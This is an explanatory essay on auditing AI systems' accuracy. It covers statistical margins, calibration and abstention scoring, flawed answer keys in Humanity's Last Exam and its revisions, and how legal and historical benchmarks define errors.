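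Average accuracy alone doesn't show how consistent a system is. Suppose two drug assistants are each right 97% of the time, but one always fails on the same 3% of questions while the other makes its mistakes at random. If an auditor asks each question four times, the first assistant will get all four tries right on 97% of the questions, and the second on only about 89% (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). A hospital could warn its staff about the questions the first assistant gets wrong, but it couldn't do this for the second because its mistakes are random.

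*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that Google researchers built to measure this kind of consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across both repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five got every family right at least once in four tries, so the failures were lapses on questions the models could answer.

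These figures do not measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they also looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the figures may have little bearing on written questions about medicines. But auditors in any field can use the same method. For example, a pharmacist can reword a drug question in three ways that should not change the answer, and a machine-learning specialist can test the system on all four versions several times.

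A stable overall score doesn't prove that individual answers are stable. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that their total scores barely changed. But in a test of 6,000 questions, the answers that change from wrong to right largely cancel out those that change from right to wrong.

### How far a score can be off by chance

Suppose the auditors ask the drug assistant 200 questions, drawn at random, and it gets 90% right. A different 200 questions would probably have given a slightly different score. If the questions are independent, the 95% margin of error is approximately

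1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 200, this is 1.96 × √(0.09/200), or about 4 percentage points. The true accuracy is therefore likely to be between 86% and 94%, which counts against the company's claim of 95%.

Now suppose the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, each group about a single drug. An assistant with wrong information about apixaban may get all five apixaban questions wrong, so the fifth question adds less information than a question about another drug would. Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between marks in the same group. For groups of *m* questions, the variance of the score (the square of its typical error) grows by a factor of

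1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five questions per group and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 3, which raises it from about 4 points to about 7. The 200 questions provide only as much information as 67 independent ones. The likely range is 83% to 97%, so the company's claim of 95% could be true after all. A pharmacist might well write questions in groups like these, because it is natural to think about one drug at a time, and would have no reason to suspect that the grouping changed the conclusion.

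Repeated tries are grouped in the same way. If the auditors ask each of 200 independent questions four times, they will have 800 marks, but if tries at the same question have a correlation of 0.8, those marks give only as much information as about 235 independent ones. The margin of error falls from 4.2 points with one try per question to 3.8 with four. Repeating questions is a good way to measure consistency, but it reduces the margin much less than adding the same number of new questions would.

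Only 16% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Breaking a score down by topic increases the margin of error because each topic has fewer questions. The 600 public questions of AA-Omniscience cover 42 topics, or about 14 questions each, and a model that got half of 14 questions right would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Jackson and colleagues warn users not to rely on results for single topics from the public set. These margins don't account for a biased choice of questions or errors in the answer key, which a larger sample would repeat.

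### Measuring stated confidence

If an assistant gives a percentage with each answer, auditors can sum up its calibration in one number, the *expected calibration error*. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and average the gaps between each bin's confidence and its share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose the assistant gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 54 right (90%), then gives 40 with 70% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so its confidence differs from its accuracy by 7 percentage points on average.

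Like Cooke's calibration score for human experts, this measure is kind to vague answers. The assistant got 78 of the 100 questions right. A rival that also got 78 right and gave a confidence of 78% every time would have a calibration error of zero, even though its percentages would be no help in deciding which answers to double-check. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes account of this:

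Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

The Brier score is the mean of (*f* − *o*)² over all answers, where *f* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. The first assistant scores 0.156 and the vaguer one 0.172, so the score favours the assistant whose confidence gives some information about whether its answers are right. Because the score mixes accuracy with calibration, auditors should report both measures.

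Measuring calibration also takes many answers. If 200 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has 20, and the measured accuracy in a bin where 90% of answers are right has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With so few answers, even a perfectly calibrated assistant would look somewhat miscalibrated.

### Scoring guesses apart from accuracy

Many AI products don't give a percentage confidence for their answers, but auditors can still check whether a system answers "I don't know" instead of guessing. Accuracy scores count both a wrong guess and an "I don't know" as not correct, so guessing can raise a system's score but can't lower it.

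AA-Omniscience keeps the two apart. Its questions cover fields including health, law, the humanities and science, and its instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues count the answers that are correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*) and incorrect (*i*), and the questions the model declines (*a*). They then calculate three figures:

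Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which means that of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and a partial answer or none to the rest. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that were wrong. A model with the same rate that got 90% of questions right would be wrong on only about 6% of all questions. Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on this test, so a buyer who saw only the accuracy figure would not have known how often it guessed.

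In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the ranking of two leading models depends on the measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had an accuracy of 58%, a hallucination rate of 11% and an index of 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 50% and an index of 48, which imply an accuracy of about 65%.

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
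|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58 | about 65 |
| Incorrect | about 5 | about 17 |
| Declined or partially correct | about 37 | about 17 |

Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Carbon ranks higher on the index because each wrong answer loses a full point. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point, which would give Carbon about 56 and Opus 5.5 about 57.

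The domain experts should set the penalty for a wrong answer before the audit starts, because statistics can't determine how large it should be. A wrong answer about apixaban could lead to a serious bleed, while an "I don't know" might mean a pharmacist spends five minutes with a reference book, so the pharmacists on an audit might want a penalty well above one point. For a historian looking for leads to check in an archive, a wrong guess may be little worse than no answer. The statistician should report the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers separately, so that readers with other needs can apply their own penalties.

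## Checking the answer key in science

Counting right and wrong answers requires an answer key, and in advanced science a correct key is hard to get. A well-documented example is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. After its organisers reviewed and published the questions, a research lab reported that many of the answers were wrong. The organisers replied with lower error estimates from their own audits, and a company that develops AI models then revised nearly half of the exam.

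### How the organisers built the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, organised the exam and introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). A later paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes how they made it. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions contributed the 2,500 public questions. Most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%. The questions include how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports and how to translate a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, and few people could check either answer.

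Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this test and went to human reviewers. The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own fields. One to three reviewers commented on each question, which cut the pool to about 6,000, and the organisers and reviewers picked the final set from these. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

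A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the contributor's answer is wrong, and both kinds of question pass the test. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and that no model gave the same wrong answer. All 2,100 would have passed, making up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. A small rate of honest mistakes among contributors could therefore become a large one in the exam. Contributors who doubted their own answers also risked losing a prize or a place on the author list if they said so.

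The reviewers were poorly placed to catch these mistakes. The questions were so specialised that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, only to judge whether the question followed the guidelines. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. A reviewer with the right doctorate could therefore approve a question that only its author had solved.

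After releasing the exam, the organisers relied on the public to find the remaining errors. They offered a bounty for error reports and checked each report by hand, consulting the question's author where necessary. They also removed questions that people could easily answer with a web search. The bounty ended on 21 March 2025, according to Scale AI, and the organisers had settled on the final 2,500 questions by 3 April.

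### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

FutureHouse, a research lab, builds AI agents that search the scientific literature. While testing an agent on the exam's chemistry and biology questions, it noticed that some official answers looked wrong. It then compared the answers to the text-only questions with published research, and reported in 2025 that 29% of them, give or take 3.7 percentage points, conflicted with the evidence. According to The Decoder, the audit combined AI analysis with human review. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed. An agent can search far more papers in a few minutes than a person can, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a paper contradicts an answer or describes a different species or temperature.

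FutureHouse had a stake in the result, since finding mistakes that human reviewers missed is good publicity for a literature agent. Its 29% figure also covers only chemistry, biology and medicine, which make up 18% of the questions, so it cannot be generalized to the rest of the exam.

The organisers' own audits gave lower figures. Before release, they had recruited students from top American universities to fully solve a sample of 200 questions. Common problems included open-ended questions, answers that depended on rounded numbers, and contributors whose submissions reviewers had mostly rejected. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam and had students solve a new sample of 200. From this they estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public questions. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 5 points.

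The "experts" in these audits were students, many of them presumably junior to the people who wrote the questions. Unlike the official reviewers, however, they had worked out the answers. A student's full solution can be better evidence of whether an answer key is correct than a professor's quick reading.

When a student flagged an error, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. The question's author may know things that no one else does, but is also defending a published answer and perhaps a prize. The organisers had reason to want a low error rate for their own exam, and their paper declares no competing interests.

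For biology, chemistry and health, the organisers' *Nature* paper reports a separate review that found about 18% disagreement. The figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, and the organisers say that this rule and its result are close to FutureHouse's. The gap between 25% and FutureHouse's 29% is small enough to come from chance or from differences in the questions covered. FutureHouse gained from a high figure and the organisers from a low one, so their rough agreement under a similar rule is more convincing than either figure alone.

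The organisers still prefer the lower figure and give several reasons why a lone reviewer may be mistaken. Sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, but outside reviewers looked for sources as if the questions were open-ended. The organisers are right about the multiple-choice questions, because an auditor should judge the same options the models saw.

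They also say that some answers come from the contributors' own unpublished experiments. This is a reasonable objection to an audit based on the literature, because a chemist who has run a reaction may know that the published account is wrong. But outsiders then have to take the chemist's word for it. The organisers' guidelines asked for unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. By that standard, a question on which competent chemists disagree does not belong in the exam, even if its author turns out to be right.

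### One dissenter or a majority

The jump from 18% to 25% came from changing the rule for combining reviewers' opinions. Simple probability shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose three reviewers check every question independently, and each wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The chance that all three pass a sound question is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If one dissent is enough, the audit will therefore flag 27% of the sound questions. If it takes a majority, at least two reviewers must make the same mistake:

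3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority rule flags only 3% of the sound questions, but it also misses more of the real errors. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of the wrong keys. At least one of the three will catch 97% of them (1 − 0.3³), while at least two will catch only 78% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³). For an exam of 1,000 questions, of which 150 have wrong keys, the results would be:

| Rule | Wrong keys flagged (of 150) | Sound questions flagged (of 850) | Share of exam flagged |
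|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 105 | 85 | 19% |
| Three reviewers, one dissent | 146 | 230 | 38% |
| Three reviewers, majority | 118 | 24 | 14% |

The true error rate is 15%, so an auditor who reported the share of questions flagged as the error rate would greatly overestimate it under the one-dissent rule. The majority rule gives a closer estimate, partly by luck, because the 32 errors it misses and the 24 sound questions it flags nearly cancel out.

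Auditors can correct for this if they know how well their reviewers perform. Let *F* be the share of the exam flagged, *f* the share of sound questions flagged, and *d* the share of wrong keys caught. The true share of wrong keys, *w*, is then

w = (F − f) / (d − f)

For the one-dissent rule, this is (0.376 − 0.271) / (0.973 − 0.271), or 15%. The auditors can estimate *f* and *d* by mixing in questions whose keys they know to be right or wrong.

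The calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently, which would not hold for three biologists who all rely on the same literature agent. A majority can also outvote the only person who knows the answer. The reviewer who remembers the decades-old paper may be defending the key, as in the organisers' account, but could just as easily be the lone dissenter. It is therefore better to investigate even a single dissent and settle the question on the evidence. The organisers did this in their discussions, although someone other than the author and the organisers should have had the final say.

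### Revising the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the whole exam, not just estimate its error rate. They work at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models, so they were revising a test on which their employer's products compete.

Alibaba first asked outside specialists to judge each question, its official answer and the accompanying explanation. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, which showed where their answers repeatedly differed from the key. Alibaba's own experts then reviewed this evidence and accepted a question only if they found nothing wrong with its wording or answer. They confirmed 668 questions without changes.

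For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction. Alibaba's experts chose between the proposals or combined them, changing as little as possible and keeping each question's original purpose. They revised 1,143 questions. They left the remaining 689 as uncertain, each with a note on the source of the doubt and a tag for the kind of specialist needed to resolve it.

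More than 668 of the 2,500 questions had correct keys, because some of the revisions changed only the explanation, which is not scored, and others repaired garbled notation. The test results allow an estimate of how many revisions mattered. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points on all the text-only questions and 29.9 points on those with a revised question or answer. Since the whole gain came from the revised questions, they must make up about 26% of the total (7.8 / 29.9), and the results for most of the other models give almost the same figure. This is well above the organisers' 15.4%, though not every edit to a question's wording means the key was wrong.

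Which questions were marked uncertain depended partly on which experts were available to check them. Zhai and colleagues tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle the correct answer. Among questions that failed the first check, they judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of those in biology and medicine to be wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they marked most of the answers uncertain. A panel with a specialist in Palmyrene might confirm some of these quickly, and the tags would help an auditor decide whom to hire. Some mathematical answers may not need a human checker, because a computer can verify a formal proof.

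Even experts' corrections can be disputed. One computer science question concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. It asked what share of the proposals would be accepted if the same model served as both. The original key gave a figure below 100%, because graphics processors carry out the two sets of calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, as the theory predicts. Their answer is better if the question is about the algorithm, but an engineer who has watched the software run might defend the original. The question should be worded to make clear whether it means the algorithm or the running software.

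Other corrections are harder to dispute. A chemistry question gave molecular masses that could not add up to its stated total, so it had no correct answer. In a physics question, the author confused several kinds of energy and got a negative value for one that must be positive.

Scores rose for all seven models in the paper's main table, by between 7.8 and 11.5 points on the full set of text-only questions. The paper summarises this as an average gain of 7 to 10 points. The models' order stayed the same, except that the revision separated two that had tied. Wrong answer keys had therefore had little effect on the ranking of these models, but they had made every score misleading as a measure of accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points and four of the other six models gained more, so the revision does not seem to have favoured the company's own model.

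The errors had also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because a model that is confident and right looks badly calibrated when the answer key is wrong. On the revised questions, the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 63 to 28. The models were somewhat less confident on questions with faulty wording, and their average confidence on these rose by 2 to 11 points after the repairs. Auditors might therefore use unusually low confidence as one clue to which questions need checking.

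The organisers have since made their own revision, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the organisers cleaned and refined the original questions with input from research communities. The new set has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, and 272 include an image. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on it are not directly comparable with its results on the original exam. The organisers also planned HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly as people reported errors. They decide which criticisms to accept for both versions, so auditors should have outside specialists solve a sample of the questions before using either one.

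### How wrong keys limit a score

A system that knew every answer would still lose a mark wherever the key was wrong. Let *w* again be the share of wrong keys, *a* the system's accuracy on the other questions, and *m* how often it gives the particular wrong answer that a wrong key requires. Then

Score = a(1 − w) + mw

A perfect system has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, so it scores 1 − *w*. If all of the organisers' 15.4% disagreement came from wrong keys, it would score 84.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. With FutureHouse's 29%, it would score 71% on the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

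The organisers used an AI model, o3-mini, to compare each answer with the key, and instructed it not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. This keeps the grading consistent, but correct answers are marked wrong when the key is wrong.

A system can score above the ceiling only by giving some of the wrong answers in the key. A few such matches may be coincidence, since a system can make the same common mistake as a question's author. But the exam's answers are public, and a model that had memorised them all would score 100%, which is higher than a system that answered every question correctly. If a score is clearly above the ceiling, auditors should suspect leakage or check whether they have overestimated the number of wrong keys.

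Even a fairly good answer key could make the drug assistant advertised as 95% accurate appear to miss that target when it has met it. Suppose 4% of the key is wrong and the assistant answers 97% of the questions correctly. If it never repeats the key's mistakes, it will score 0.97 × 0.96, or about 93%. If more than 5% of the key were wrong, even a perfect assistant would score below 95%.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong is the cheapest remedy, but it biases the result in the company's favour. It restores marks the assistant should have had but keeps the marks it gained by making the same mistake as the key. Auditors should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right, and mix the two groups so that the pharmacists do not know which is which.

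## Deciding what counts as an error in law and history

The right answer to a legal question may differ between Ohio and Texas or change from one year to the next, and a historical question may have several answers that good historians would defend. A chemistry question, by contrast, usually has a right answer even when the answer key is wrong. Auditors in law and history therefore need written rules for what counts as an error, and those rules determine who can mark the answers.

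### Marking the answer and its source separately

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, launched AI assistants for lawyers in late 2023. Each assistant searches its company's database of cases and statutes and writes an answer from what it finds, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the two companies' assistants on 202 questions: 80 general questions of law, 70 on points that vary between courts or had recently changed, 22 with a false premise, and 30 that asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

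The researchers *preregistered* the questions, filing them with a public registry before running the test. Otherwise they could have tried many questions and published only the ones that the assistants got wrong. They later reworded a few questions to correct mistakes or make the wording clearer. Leaving out the reworded questions lowers the legal assistants' error rates by only one or two percentage points.

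Raters first judged whether each answer was correct. A single false statement, even on a side issue, made an answer incorrect, but a true answer that left something out still counted as correct. The raters then checked the sources of the correct answers. An answer was *grounded* if its sources supported its main points, *ungrounded* if a main point had no source, and *misgrounded* if a source did not support the point it was cited for. Magesh and colleagues counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

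LexisNexis's promise could be true in a narrow sense and still be worth little under this definition. Magesh and colleagues point out that an assistant would never cite a fake case if it answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case.

The researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024. Both companies have since released newer products, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also tested GPT-4 without a legal database for comparison.

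| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinations as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 | 37 | 34 | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 85 | 51 | 66 | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 40 | 128 | 34 | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 17 | 87 | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions. But Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were hallucinations.

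Failing an answer for any false statement also penalizes assistants that write longer answers. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Suppose each statement has a 3% chance of being false. An answer with five statements then has a 14% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97⁵), and an answer with twelve has a 31% chance. A company could lower its error rate under this rule by shortening its answers. Auditors could prevent this by marking each statement separately, but they would have to agree on where one statement ends and the next begins.

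Magesh and colleagues relied on their own legal expertise to mark the answers. One of three raters marked each answer. A fourth, who had seen only the written rules, marked 48 answers again and reached the same final verdict on 41, or 85.4%. The kappa was 0.77, which is substantial agreement after allowing for chance. Other people can evidently follow the rules, but raters can agree closely while applying a rule that is too harsh or too lenient. The researchers also don't mention hiding which assistant wrote each answer, so a rater who expected one assistant to do badly might have marked it more severely.

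Access was difficult too. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries, so the researchers pasted in each question by hand. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's assistant. It granted access only after the researchers had released their first results, which covered its more limited Practical Law product. Thomson Reuters said that its own tests had found fewer hallucinations, according to *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in the online law journal LLRX. The article also quotes a legal blog's complaint that the vendors had not published their internal data.

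### A real case cited for the opposite of its ruling

Benjamin Robers took part in a mortgage fraud. The banks repossessed two houses securing the loans and sold them for less than the loan amounts. Under federal law, a fraudster owes victims what they lost, minus the value of any part of it they got back. Robers argued that the banks got part of their property back when they took the houses, before prices fell further. In *Robers v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that because the banks had lost money, receiving the houses did not count as getting any of it back. Robers owed about $220,000, the roughly $500,000 the banks had lent minus the $280,000 they received from selling the houses.

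When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's assistant, it answered that receiving the collateral counts as a return of part of the loan, and it cited *Robers* as the case that established this. The justices in *Robers* ruled the opposite. A rater who looked up the case would find that it exists and deals with exactly this issue. Searching the opinion for "collateral" would turn up plenty of matches, because the justices discuss Robers's argument before they reject it. To catch the error, a rater would have to read the opinion and be able to tell the ruling from the losing side's argument.

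Magesh and colleagues' raters would mark this answer incorrect because it misstates the law, and they would not then rate its source. If the assistant had stated the rule correctly but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 case on police questioning, the answer would be misgrounded. A lawyer who copied that citation into a brief would be embarrassed in court even though the brief stated the law correctly.

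Overruled cases are harder to catch. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching a car for the driver's identity papers as good law, and cited the decision that overturned it. To catch this, raters need a *citator*, an index of how later courts have treated each case, and must know which courts can overrule which. Magesh and colleagues concede that an overruled case may still help a lawyer begin research, but they count it as an error, which seems right for a tool whose makers advertise reliable citations.

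The checks call for different amounts of expertise:

| Check | Example of an error | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | An invented case | Anyone with access to a legal database |
| Is the citation in the right form? | A year that is off by one | A paralegal with a citation manual |
| Does the case support the statement? | *Robers* cited for the opposite of its ruling | Someone with legal training who reads the opinion |
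| Is the case still good law? | A rule that a later court has overturned | A lawyer with a citator |
| Does it apply to this question? | A tax court deadline given for a bankruptcy case | A lawyer who works in that field or jurisdiction |

An audit that only checked whether cited cases exist would be cheap, but it would miss errors that still reach the courts. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over briefs prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel. LLRX reports that the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One case can't show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes, and the lawyer had left the checking to staff.

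### When law firms write the answer key

Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, published two reports on legal products in 2025. The February report tested products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow on tasks such as summarising documents and editing contracts. Eight law firms supplied sample questions and documents, four of them anonymously, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. LexisNexis withdrew from the study and told Artificial Lawyer, for *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), that a major product upgrade had made the analysis out of date.

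Vals AI's October report, *VLAIR* (2025), dealt with legal research. Law firms including Reed Smith, Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss wrote 200 questions with reference answers and listed the sources they expected to see. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then marked each response without knowing who or what had written it. Vals AI averaged their marks and sent any score of zero to a third marker.

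Only Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and OpenAI's ChatGPT appear in the results of Vals AI's benchmark of legal and general AI. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in. vLex agreed to take part but later withdrew, telling LawSites that the test was not designed for enterprise products (*Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). Vals AI lets vendors withdraw at any time before publication, and some participants are its customers, so the results may make the industry's products look better than they are.

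The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. Markers gave 0 to 3 points for accuracy. An answer that reached the right conclusion with minor errors or omissions got 2 points, and one with errors serious enough to make the whole answer unreliable got 1.

An average on such a scale doesn't show how many answers contain errors. The AI products had accuracy scores of 78% to 81%, and LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* concludes that roughly one in five responses contains errors. But a product that got 3 points on 40% of the questions and 2 points on the rest would also score 80%, with some flaw in most of its answers and no wrong conclusions. So would a product that was perfect on 80% of the questions and wrong on the rest. Lawyers would much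 prefer the first product, so auditors should publish how many answers got each mark.

Vals AI's scoring of sources also has a gap. Its criteria call for sources that support the answer's statements, but its description of full marks requires only that the citations include those in the reference answer. A marker who followed that description could give Westlaw's answer about *Robers* no points for accuracy and full marks for everything else, for an overall score of 50%.

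The reference answers also affected how the lawyers compared with the AI products. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers' short answer, which said little about the exceptions, scored 18%, while the AI products' long answers scored 80% to 100%. Vals AI acknowledges that brevity may have lowered the lawyers' scores. A client who had asked for a quick answer might disagree with the low mark, although one who wanted the exceptions would agree with it.

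On another question, practical experience helped the lawyers. It asked whether California law allows a buyer to cancel a deal, or to claim triple damages, if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The law firm meant a sale of securities. The lawyers understood this and scored 100%, while some of the AI products took the question to be about real estate. Someone who markets property might have read it the same way. The published reference answer mentions damages but not triple damages, although the question asked about them. If a second firm had answered each question before the test, it would probably have found both the ambiguity and the omission.

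Legal answer keys also go out of date. A law firm wrote in one key that, as of March 2025, three states required hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. Colorado, one of the three, repealed its law with effect from 1 July, and Vals AI collected the responses during the first three weeks of that month. An answer that listed only the other two states could be right about the law then in force and still not match the key. Auditors should ask about the law on a stated date or have a lawyer recheck the key on the day of the test.

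Vals AI's later tests cover AI models rather than the legal research products that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell. For its *Immigration Bench*, updated in October 2026, experts wrote 262 questions about US immigration and a rubric for each. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, met 75.4% of the rubric items on average but met every item on only 26.3% of the questions. The same model scores 88.5% on Vals AI's *LegalBench* page, which reports results on a set of public legal reasoning tasks. A company could therefore advertise any of these three figures as a measure of how well the model does in law. The lowest may be the most relevant to an immigrant about to file an application, if the model missed important items.

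The models did worst on recent changes in the law. They met 64.0% of the items on established immigration law but only 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. Even with web search, the best model met 43.1% of the items on recent rules. A rater who had stopped practising in 2024 might miss the same errors.

Auditing legal answers also takes local knowledge. *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a November 2026 test of 23 models on everyday legal problems, by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services. A professor of housing law may not know which office in a given county helps tenants facing eviction, but someone who works at a legal aid clinic there will. Auditors also need to know the law of the country in question. LLRX describes a study of 2024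 models in which the hallucination rate for the same legal scenarios was 45% in Los Angeles, 55% in London and 61% in Sydney, and a panel of American lawyers could not have marked all three sets of answers.

### Facts, consensus and interpretation in history

Some historical claims can be marked right or wrong more confidently than others. Claims about the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression, are an example. A rater can confirm from the statute that Roosevelt signed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933. No single document proves that leaving the gold standard helped the economy recover, but most economic historians accept that it did, so an answer that flatly denied it would mislead readers about the state of the field. Historians and economists still disagree about whether the New Deal as a whole shortened or prolonged the Depression, so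 an auditor who marked either view wrong would be taking a side.

Raters can need a marking rule even for documented facts. George Washington was born on 11 February 1731 by the calendar then used in Virginia, and on 22 February 1732 by the modern one. A rater whose answer key had only the modern date would mark down an answer copied correctly from a record of the time. Humphries, Leddy and colleagues also had to decide what to count as an error in *Unlocking the Archives* (2024), when they tested how well AI models transcribe handwritten documents from the 18th and 19th centuries. They calculated error rates both with and without differences in capitals and punctuation, which matter to an editor of historical letters but not to someone searching them for a name.

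In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark* (2024), Hauser, Kondor and colleagues marked statements about evidence as well as statements about the past. Their benchmark, Hist-LLM, draws on the Seshat Global History Databank, in which researchers record whether past societies had particular features, such as scale armour or a professional army. It has 36,000 data points on 600 societies, from the Neolithic period to the Industrial Revolution. Experts and graduate research assistants assembled and reviewed the data.

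The coders enter "present" or "absent" when they have direct evidence, and "inferred present" or "inferred absent" when they reason from indirect evidence. For example, if archaeologists have found armour from a society's early and late periods but none from the years between, a coder might enter "inferred present" for the gap. The AI models had to choose among the same four labels.

Hauser and colleagues used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of correct answers for each label. If 70% of the data points were "present", a model that always answered "present" would be right 70% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 25%, the same as random guessing among the four labels. The best of the seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46%. The result is weak evidence about current models, but the marking scheme is still useful.

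A model that answers "present" when the correct label is "inferred present" is right about the society but gets no credit because it is wrong about the strength of the evidence. This rule is sensible for historians, who need to know whether a claim rests on an excavated object or on someone's reasoning, but it may be too strict for a museum visitor. Auditors could report one score for all four labels and another that merges each inferred label with its direct counterpart.

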